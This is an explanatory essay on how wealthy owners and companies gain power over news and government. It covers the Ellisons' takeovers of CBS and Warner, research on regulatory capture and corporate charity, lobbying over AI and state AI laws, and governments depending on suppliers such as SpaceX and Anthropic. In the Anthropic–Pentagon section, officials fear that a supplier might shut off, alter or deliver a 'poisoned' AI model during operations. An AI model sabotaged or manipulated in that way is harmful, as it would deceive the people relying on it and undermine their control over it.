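Oracle rents out computing power, and in 2025 investors came to expect enormous demand for it from AI companies. Burleigh (2026), in *Oracle’s Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires*, reports that Ellison, who owns about 40% of Oracle, gained $101 billion overnight that September. His fortune reached $393 billion, briefly making him the richest person in the world. By late November 2026 it had fallen to $139 billion, and he had lost most of what the AI boom had added. Investors had begun to worry about Oracle's debt and data centre spending, and its shares had fallen from a peak of $345 to about $102, their lowest price since January 2024.

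The boom helped with one of the two big purchases. Skydance, the film company run by Ellison's son David, agreed in July 2024 to merge with CBS's owner, Paramount, in an $8 billion deal that the family could have afforded without the boom. News of a planned bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, appeared the day after Oracle's surge in September 2025, and that December Larry Ellison personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing. The takeover closed on 6 October 2026 at a price of $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt, according to ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026). The $81 billion was about a fifth of Ellison's fortune at its peak and well over half of what he had left in November 2026. Other investors and lenders shared the cost, but it is hard to imagine the family making the same guarantee a year later.

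### New editors at CBS

In October 2025 David Ellison made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. Weiss had no experience in television. She had founded The Free Press, a centre-right news site that the Ellisons also bought. *Firings at CBS' '60 Minutes' reflect the fight for media control* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that by early June 2026, four of the seven correspondents who had posed together for a portrait in 2023 had left *60 Minutes*, the network's best-known programme. CBS dismissed three of them, and Anderson Cooper left because he was worried about the direction of coverage.

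Weiss and the new executive producer, Nick Bilton, argue that the programme must change before streaming makes it irrelevant. The three dismissed correspondents accuse management of pushing political bias into their stories. CBS rejected the accusations made by two of them. Bilton, citing insubordination, fired the third, Scott Pelley, after Pelley attacked him at a staff meeting.

On 21 December 2025 Weiss pulled a report about migrants whom the Trump administration had sent to a harsh prison in El Salvador, because she thought it did not adequately present the administration's side. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, called the decision political. CBS had already sent the programme to a Canadian broadcaster, which put the original online, so viewers could compare it with the version CBS broadcast four weeks later. *CBS airs '60 Minutes' report on Trump deportations that was suddenly pulled*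 (Bauder, 2026) found that the body of the report was unchanged, but that CBS had added a new introduction and statements from the administration. Weiss had delayed the story and softened its ending but had not suppressed it, though the leak may have made suppressing it impossible.

### The price of approval

A television network is harder to buy than a website because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve the transfer of its stations' licences. While CBS's owner, Paramount, waited for approval of its sale to Skydance, Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his 2024 opponent. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle the lawsuit, which many lawyers considered weak. The FCC (2025) approved the sale about three weeks later, after Skydance had promised to offer a range of political viewpoints, keep an ombudsman for at least two years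 to hear complaints of bias, and have no diversity programmes.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the promises as a way to win back public trust in the news. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the deal, accused the agency of using its power to force the settlement, according to TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*. Paramount denied any connection between the settlement and the deal. Even if there was none, a company that needs a regulator's approval has an obvious reason to please the president who appointed the regulator. In this case, the government gained some influence over a news organisation before the new owner had any political influence from owning it.

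The purchase of Warner gave officials another chance to apply pressure. Warner first agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix, which would have left CNN in a separate company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump said publicly that CNN should have a new owner. Michigan Public's *States sue to stop Paramount-Warner Bros blockbuster merger* (2026) called his remarks a sharp break with earlier presidents, who tended to leave such decisions to regulators. Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer, and the Justice Department cleared Paramount's purchase in June 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the department was "just picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’*, 2026). But the department may have thought the merger was lawful, so the clearance doesn't prove that the Ellisons received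 a favour.

California and eleven other states, whose governments did not answer to Trump, sued in July over Paramount's purchase of Warner. The companies soon agreed to wait for a ruling or until June 2027, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026). From October, each day of delay would cost Paramount $7 million, owed to Warner's shareholders. Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted* reports that Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota wanted CNN sold off, but they did not get the sale. The September settlement mostly concerned jobs and film production. It also guaranteed CBS News and CNN independent editorial boards, according to *Paramount Execs Settle with AG Bonta Over Warner Acquisition* (2026).

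That guarantee looks weak, and Darcy (2026) found in *Ellison’s Bonta Blowout* that CNN staff were sceptical of it. CNN kept its chief, Mark Thompson, and Weiss has no authority over him. But Thompson and Weiss both report to David Ellison and his co-chief executive (Katz, 2026, *Mark Thompson Stays Atop CNN as Skydance Keeps Bari Weiss at CBS*), so Ellison could presumably replace either.

The president had the most leverage in the sale of TikTok. A 2024 law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban, and let the president decide whether a sale met the law's terms. Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it, then approved a joint venture that took over in January 2026. Oracle owns 15% of the venture, stores American users' data and oversees the retraining of the recommendation algorithm. It can't run the platform alone, because two other investors also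 hold 15% each and ByteDance kept just under 20%. In the first days, some users complained that TikTok was hiding posts critical of Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and nobody has published good evidence that the new owners changed the ranking to favour anyone.

### Do owners change the news, and does the news change votes?

CBS might have altered its coverage under any owner, since television news was losing its audience. Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019) addresses this problem by studying a small group of local television stations that the conservative broadcaster Sinclair bought in 2017. It uses transcripts from 743 stations to compare these with others in the same cities, which had the same viewers and local events to report. After the purchase, the stations gave about three percentage points more of their airtime to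 national politics, an increase of roughly a quarter, and less to local politics. Their language also moved to the right. Rival stations in those cities did not change in the same way, so the new owner was probably the cause.

In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Ali Yurukoglu measured how watching Fox News affects voting. Fox viewers are mostly conservative already, so comparing them with other voters proves little. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used Fox's channel number, because people flicking through channels tend to stop at low numbers. Cable companies had given Fox a low number in some towns and a high one in others, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of the presidential vote was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

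They used this to build a model of how viewers' opinions develop over several years. It implies that without Fox News the Republican share would have been 0.5 points lower in 2000 and 6.3 points lower in 2008. The second figure is very large, but it depends on assumptions about how persuasion accumulates and is much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate. The model also suggests that cable news could move far more votes if one owner held several channels, as Silvio Berlusconi did in Italy.

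### Viewers and rivals

An owner who changes an outlet can lose some of its audience. Sinclair's new stations lost a few viewers. More than 250,000 people cancelled subscriptions to *The Washington Post* in 2024 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing Harris. *MAGA-Curious CBS Boss Hit by '60 Minutes' Ratings Slump* (Neal, 2026) reports that *60 Minutes* averaged 8.3 million viewers in the first nine episodes of its new season, 16% fewer than in the previous season. Its audience had grown by 9% the season before.

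Some of the fall had nothing to do with Weiss. Porter (2026) dislikes her changes but thought, in *Weekly on-air ratings, Sept. 7-13*, that football scheduling explained most of a 21% drop for the season's first episode. Katz (2026) reported in *‘60 Minutes’ Ratings Drop 15% Without NFL Lead-In* that the second episode did 5% better than its equivalent a year earlier.

The programme also became tougher on Trump than its critics had expected. Neal writes that Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist whom Weiss had hired, won wide praise for asking Trump difficult questions after the midterm elections. By then the Warner takeover had closed, so the Ellisons had less to lose by annoying him. Alternatively, CBS may have wanted its viewers back, or thought a president who had just lost Congress was safer to challenge.

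Rival outlets also limit an owner's power, because they can report what he leaves out. The Ellisons own CBS and CNN, but ABC, NBC, Fox and the large newspapers belong to others. Montesinos came much closer to silencing the news, but he had not bought Canal N, a small subscription channel with too few viewers to seem worth a bribe. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000, and the larger channels could no longer ignore the story. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections, and by the end of November he was out of office.

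## Funding think tanks, charities and research, and winning over regulators

Before an agency restricts a chemical or sets a safety test for AI models, it needs to know what the rule would cost and whether it would work. Much of that information comes from companies, lobbyists, think tanks and academics, and a rich company can pay all of them. Few outsiders can check what officials hear about a technical rule.

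### Why regulators come to favour an industry

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the country's bill for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. The theory of regulatory capture that grew out of his article goes roughly like this:

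1. A few firms get the gains. Stigler thought the oil industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, so it had good reason to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions.
2. Everyone else shares the cost. $5 billion came to about $24 per American, and learning about the quota and organising against it would have cost most people more than that.
3. Legislators respond to the side that is paying attention. One who opposed the quota could expect the industry to back a rival, and few voters would have noticed what she had done for them.
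4. The regulator has to ask the industry for information. A company knows its own costs and risks best and can choose what to reveal. Stigler wrote mainly about voters' ignorance, and later economists such as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed this step.

Stigler expected industries to favor rules that keep competitors out over cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of the cash. When he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

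Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay on ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed, which seems right. His statistics on occupational licensing were weak, and within a decade of the article Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking over the objections of many protected firms. The theory is more useful for predicting when an industry will win. Stigler found, for example, that states with a lot of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, presumably because farmers were an organised group of customers who would have paid the higher fees.

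### Charitable gifts with political uses

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying, but their charitable gifts attract much less attention. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, followed the grants of 324 foundations belonging to large companies from 1998 to 2014. They used lobbying reports to find the issues each company lobbied on, and committee lists to find the members of Congress who handled those issues. Committee seats change hands, so a district's importance to a company can change sharply from one Congress to the next.

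When a district's representative joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that district. When a representative left Congress, corporate foundations gave less to charities in the district for a while. The companies' political action committees (PACs), which give money to candidates, followed the same pattern. A charity with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar charity without one.

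Bertrand and colleagues then estimated how much corporate charity was political, assuming that all PAC money was. PAC contributions rose by about 0.637%, and charitable gifts by about 0.040%, for each 1% increase in the number of relevant issues a legislator handled. Dividing the second figure by the first gave an estimate that 6.3% of corporate charity was political. That share of the $18 billion companies gave in 2014 is $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year. The estimate would double if a committee seat raised the value of PAC money twice as much as it raised the value of charity. The study did not measure what companies received in return for their giving.

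Companies also give to nonprofits that advise regulators. Federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. An official can easily discount a company's comment as self-interested, but may take the same point more seriously from a health charity. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations.

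A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' were, and closer than its own were without a recent gift. When a recently funded nonprofit also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comments.

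The companies may have bought these opinions. The Coca-Cola Foundation once gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Or the companies may have found nonprofits that already agreed with them and helped those groups speak up. The timing makes it a little more likely that nonprofits echoed the companies for money, but a company could also choose new allies for each new issue. In both cases, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant will think that two independent groups have reached the same view. The study does not show that agencies changed their rules, since an official can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it.

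### What a lobbyist's contacts are worth

Many lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. They often say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy, while critics say it is for their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the two by looking at what happened to lobbyists when a senator they had worked for left office. These lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in the Senate.

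The aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior. *The Power of K Street*, an article by the same researchers using slightly earlier estimates, put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. So clients pay for access to particular politicians. But lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which must have come from their knowledge and their other contacts. The study also can't show whether the clients' access changed any laws.

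### AI companies and the people who study AI

AI companies have unusual influence over expertise because they employ so many of the experts. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, compared with 11% in 2010. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry, argues that corporate influence has steered the field towards ever larger models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Academics who want to study those models often depend on the companies for access or computing power.

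Companies also produce their own policy research. In 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* through its Anthropic Institute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites it as evidence that companies are racing to automate AI research, and argues that governments should keep the ability to stop them. Company-funded research can therefore help people who want to restrain the company, although the company still decides what its researchers study and publish.

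Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are the opinions of a small group, some of whom may have wanted to please their own funders. Still, the interviews suggest that counts of lobbying expenses or campaign money miss much of what worries people who work on AI policy.

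### Fellows, foundations and a very large pledge

In October 2023 Politico reported that a philanthropic network was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits the fellows and helps place them.

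Critics objected that the network was mostly concerned with AI catastrophes and was drawing attention away from harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to its ties with AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million when it was a nonprofit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Strict licensing, which some in the network favoured, might have protected both companies from new competitors. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funders and did not tell fellows what to think. The reporting established who paid the fellows but not whether the money changed their advice. (Politico later reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund a different group of fellows in the Senate.)

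Much larger sums may follow. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the closing price on the first day of trading, the pledged shares would be worth at least $112 billion, more than six times what all American companies gave to charity in 2014. The founders can give away these shares without losing control of Anthropic, because they hold most of the votes through a separate special share.

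Most of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI policy, such as medicine. But even 1% of the Anthropic pledges would be over $1 billion, enough to fund many think tanks and professorships. A foundation that holds AI shares also loses money if strict regulation lowers their price, which gives the people it funds a reason to be careful about supporting such regulation.

### Officials with AI investments

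David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if it decides an official's interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Sacks sold many of his holdings and received waivers for AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025, The New York Times found that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict and said he had followed the ethics rules.

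Another White House adviser on AI, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund Leading the Future. Neither man's background proves that money changed policy, since Trump may have picked them because he already agreed with them.

### The case for letting industry pay for advice

Officials who refused all advice from people with a stake in the outcome would often know less. AI companies hold most of the test results on their newest models, and governments struggle to match the companies' salaries. Independent experts also need funding, which has often come from philanthropists with their own views on AI.

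Donors also disagree, which gives officials a chance to hear both sides. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", while his critics complained about his investments. Officials benefit from this competition only if they know who is paying whom, and the comments that Bertrand and colleagues studied show that they may not.

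Stigler would have been suspicious of donors who, like Anthropic, want stricter rules for their own industry, because an established company can benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. This concern applies more to the licensing system that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to the Senate in 2023 than to rules that exempt all but the largest developers.

### The fight over state AI laws

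Congress had passed no general law on AI by 2025, so states were writing their own. Many companies wanted a federal law that would override ("pre-empt") these state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Pre-emption would have benefited a few companies, as in Stigler's theory, but its opponents were better organised than the scattered consumers he described. State attorneys general, legislators and child-safety groups had campaigned against the ban, and Tennessee's musicians wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it. Supporters then tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

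The industry did better with the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued each time that neither the president nor the agency could cancel state laws. That is largely correct, since the power to override them comes from the Constitution and acts of Congress.

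In May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, based mainly on giving people notice. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled yet. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, though Polis had had doubts about the law since he signed it. Other states kept regulating AI, and New York's governor signed a softened version of the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order.

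Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to find a compromise. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

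In July they joined other members in proposing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, and would place lighter duties on smaller developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add obligations for developers in those areas, but could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

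Trahan went further on 19 November, after the Democrats had won the midterms, calling for the bill to set a "floor" that would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

By early December 2026, the industry's allies had obtained an executive order, a task force and a proposed policy statement, but no statute. This shows influence on the executive branch, though it is hard to say how much of it the industry gained by spending money. Barnett classes AI companies' political influence as reversible, and a new president could cancel the order. Delaying regulation could still do lasting harm if someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime, which he considers almost impossible to undo. Democrats take over the House in January. If they pass Trahan's version, companies will still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is much of what they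 wanted pre-emption to end.

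## Governments that depend on one technology supplier

A company can also gain power over a government by selling it something it can't easily replace. A company that runs a government's satellite links or AI models may be able to switch them off, whereas Jakob Fugger could only refuse Charles V the next loan. Elon Musk's SpaceX reportedly switched off satellite links Ukraine was using during an offensive in 2022. But when Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop two limits on how the US military could use its models, the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business.

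### What each side would lose

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade gives a country power over partners that depend on it. One of his examples was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought well over half of Bulgaria's exports but got less than 2% of its imports from Bulgaria. Ending the trade would have ruined many Bulgarians and barely affected Germany, so Germany could expect political favours without making a threat. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find other partners.

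A supplier's leverage depends on what the customer would lose without the service, compared with what the supplier would lose without the customer. Suppose a ministry runs all its communications on one company's network. The service is worth $50 million a month more to the ministry than the fee it pays, and it earns the company a profit of $4 million a month. A rival could provide an equally good service at the same price, but installing it would cost $20 million and take a year. The company would also need a year to find another customer.

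If the company cuts the service overnight, the ministry loses 12 × $50 million + $20 million = $620 million, and the company loses 12 × $4 million = $48 million. Almost all of the ministry's loss comes from the wait:

| Time without the service | Ministry's loss | Supplier's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | $620 million | $48 million |
| 6 months | $320 million | $48 million |
| 1 month | $70 million | $48 million |
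| None | $20 million | $48 million |

If the contract required six months' notice, the ministry would lose roughly half as much, because it could install the replacement while the old service was still running. With a year's notice, the company would have more to lose than the ministry.

A supplier's leverage over a government depends little on the size of its fee. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible share of the cost of the chips that need it. Even a large rise in its price barely affects the price of a chip, but nobody can make the chip without it.

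Besides switching suppliers, a government can prosecute or blacklist a company under its jurisdiction. If the government in the example could destroy $1 billion of the company's other business, the company would have more to lose than the government, even if the ministry had to wait the full year.

### Starlink in Ukraine

As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk turned it on within hours, and the first terminals soon arrived. They were small and hard to jam, and they worked where shelling had destroyed the phone masts. Soldiers used them to send drone video to artillery crews, who could then correct their aim. By mid-2023 Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals,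 including those in hospitals and businesses.

SpaceX could turn Starlink off area by area. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost contact with one another, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to surround Russian troops in Beryslav failed. Some of Reuters' sources thought Musk feared that Russia would respond to a defeat with nuclear weapons.

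SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier said he would never do such a thing. The account of the order comes from anonymous sources. The outages are better established, because Ukrainian officials described them to the Financial Times within days. But coverage might also have failed because SpaceX had not yet extended it to recaptured land. Musk has acknowledged a separate decision the same month to refuse a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

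SpaceX had little to lose financially by leaving Ukraine, and might even have saved money. In a letter that September, later obtained by CNN, it asked the Pentagon to take over the bill, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the next year. By the company's figures, governments and other donors had helped pay for about 85% of the terminals but covered only about 30% of the cost of service.

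Musk dropped the request after it became public, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the contract let the Pentagon decide where 400 to 500 new terminals would work, about 1% of the terminals in the country. By 2025, Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service. When Poland's foreign minister suggested that his country might need a more reliable supplier, Musk promised not to cut Ukraine off but added that there was "no substitute for Starlink".

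Ukraine has had no alternative to Starlink on the same scale. Germany paid for it to use the French company Eutelsat, which had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine in April 2025 and about 650 satellites, compared with Starlink's more than 7,000. The European Union has ordered its own network but does not expect it to be working before about 2030. Ukraine became more dependent on Starlink in November 2025, when its largest mobile operator began sending text messages through the service. In February 2026 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked terminals that were not on a list approved by Ukraine. This cut off many Russian units that had obtained terminals illegally and come to rely on them.

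### A threat that lasted a few hours

On 5 June 2025 Elon Musk, who had just left the Trump administration, was arguing publicly with the president about a budget bill. When Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies, Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon was then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had returned from its first crewed test without its crew because of technical faults, and NASA's other option was to buy seats from Russia.

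Musk withdrew the threat the same evening, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off. Trump did not cancel the contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed them and decided most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end. SpaceX could have survived without NASA, since Musk expected the agency to provide only about $1.1 billion of the company's $15.5 billion revenue that year. But a president could have hurt the company in many other ways.

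SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, well over four-fifths of all American attempts to reach orbit. That share overstates the government's dependence on SpaceX, because most of the rockets carried the company's own Starlink satellites. In April 2025, the Space Force awarded 54 of its most demanding military missions, to be launched over several years. It gave 28 to SpaceX and split the rest between two competitors.

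### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI made possible in mass surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

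Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors". He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

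Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

The government's strongest argument is that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had wanted commanders to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also feared that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military needs more certainty from a supplier it relies on.

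Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon also tested every new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and later argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth used applies to sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation saying they were "very close" to a deal. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

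Hegseth had also relied on a 2018 procurement law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review his use of it. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the company might justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. The 2018 law covers suppliers that could "manipulate" a system, and according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read this as requiring no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter.

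Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would make any contractor a security risk if it was willing to enforce a limit the Pentagon found unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Lin's order remained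 in force after the September ruling (杨, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*). The Pentagon therefore seems able to keep Claude out of its own systems, but not to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Why Ukraine gave way and the Pentagon did not

Every part of Hirschman's calculation favoured Musk. Ukraine had no other network to use, had no legal power over a company in the United States, and needed the service that day, while SpaceX was giving much of it away.

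The Pentagon had other suppliers and could take six months to switch to them. Anthropic couldn't switch off the models already in use, so its refusal of new terms didn't suddenly leave the Pentagon without them. The Pentagon could also do Anthropic far more damage than the loss of its contract would. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Lin suspended the measures in March, which may be why Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

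In the Dragon dispute, the American government had the same legal powers over SpaceX as over Anthropic, but it had no good replacement for Dragon and left the contracts alone. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Anthropic. In April 2026, weeks after Trump's order, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using it. Three disputes can't prove a rule, especially when they involve people as unpredictable as Musk and Trump, but they suggest that a government finds it hard to punish a company it can't replace, however strong its legal powers.

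### How many suppliers there are

Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which regulators use to judge mergers. To calculate it, square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The figures are as of July 2026:

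| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models, by usage | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

One company also supplies about 86% of AI chips, which by itself puts the index for that market at about 7,400 or more.

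The figure that makes the market for models look competitive comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that lets developers switch between models. Chinese models accounted for about two-thirds of the use there, and the Pentagon is very unlikely to install them. Its suppliers also need security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months. A defence ministry therefore has far fewer than nine practical choices. The cloud figure can also mislead, because an agency that keeps all its records with one company may be locked in however many competitors that company has.

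Governments limit how the owners of the most concentrated businesses can use their position, so states hold most of the leverage in these businesses. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced machines. China, which produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

### One operation and a whole government

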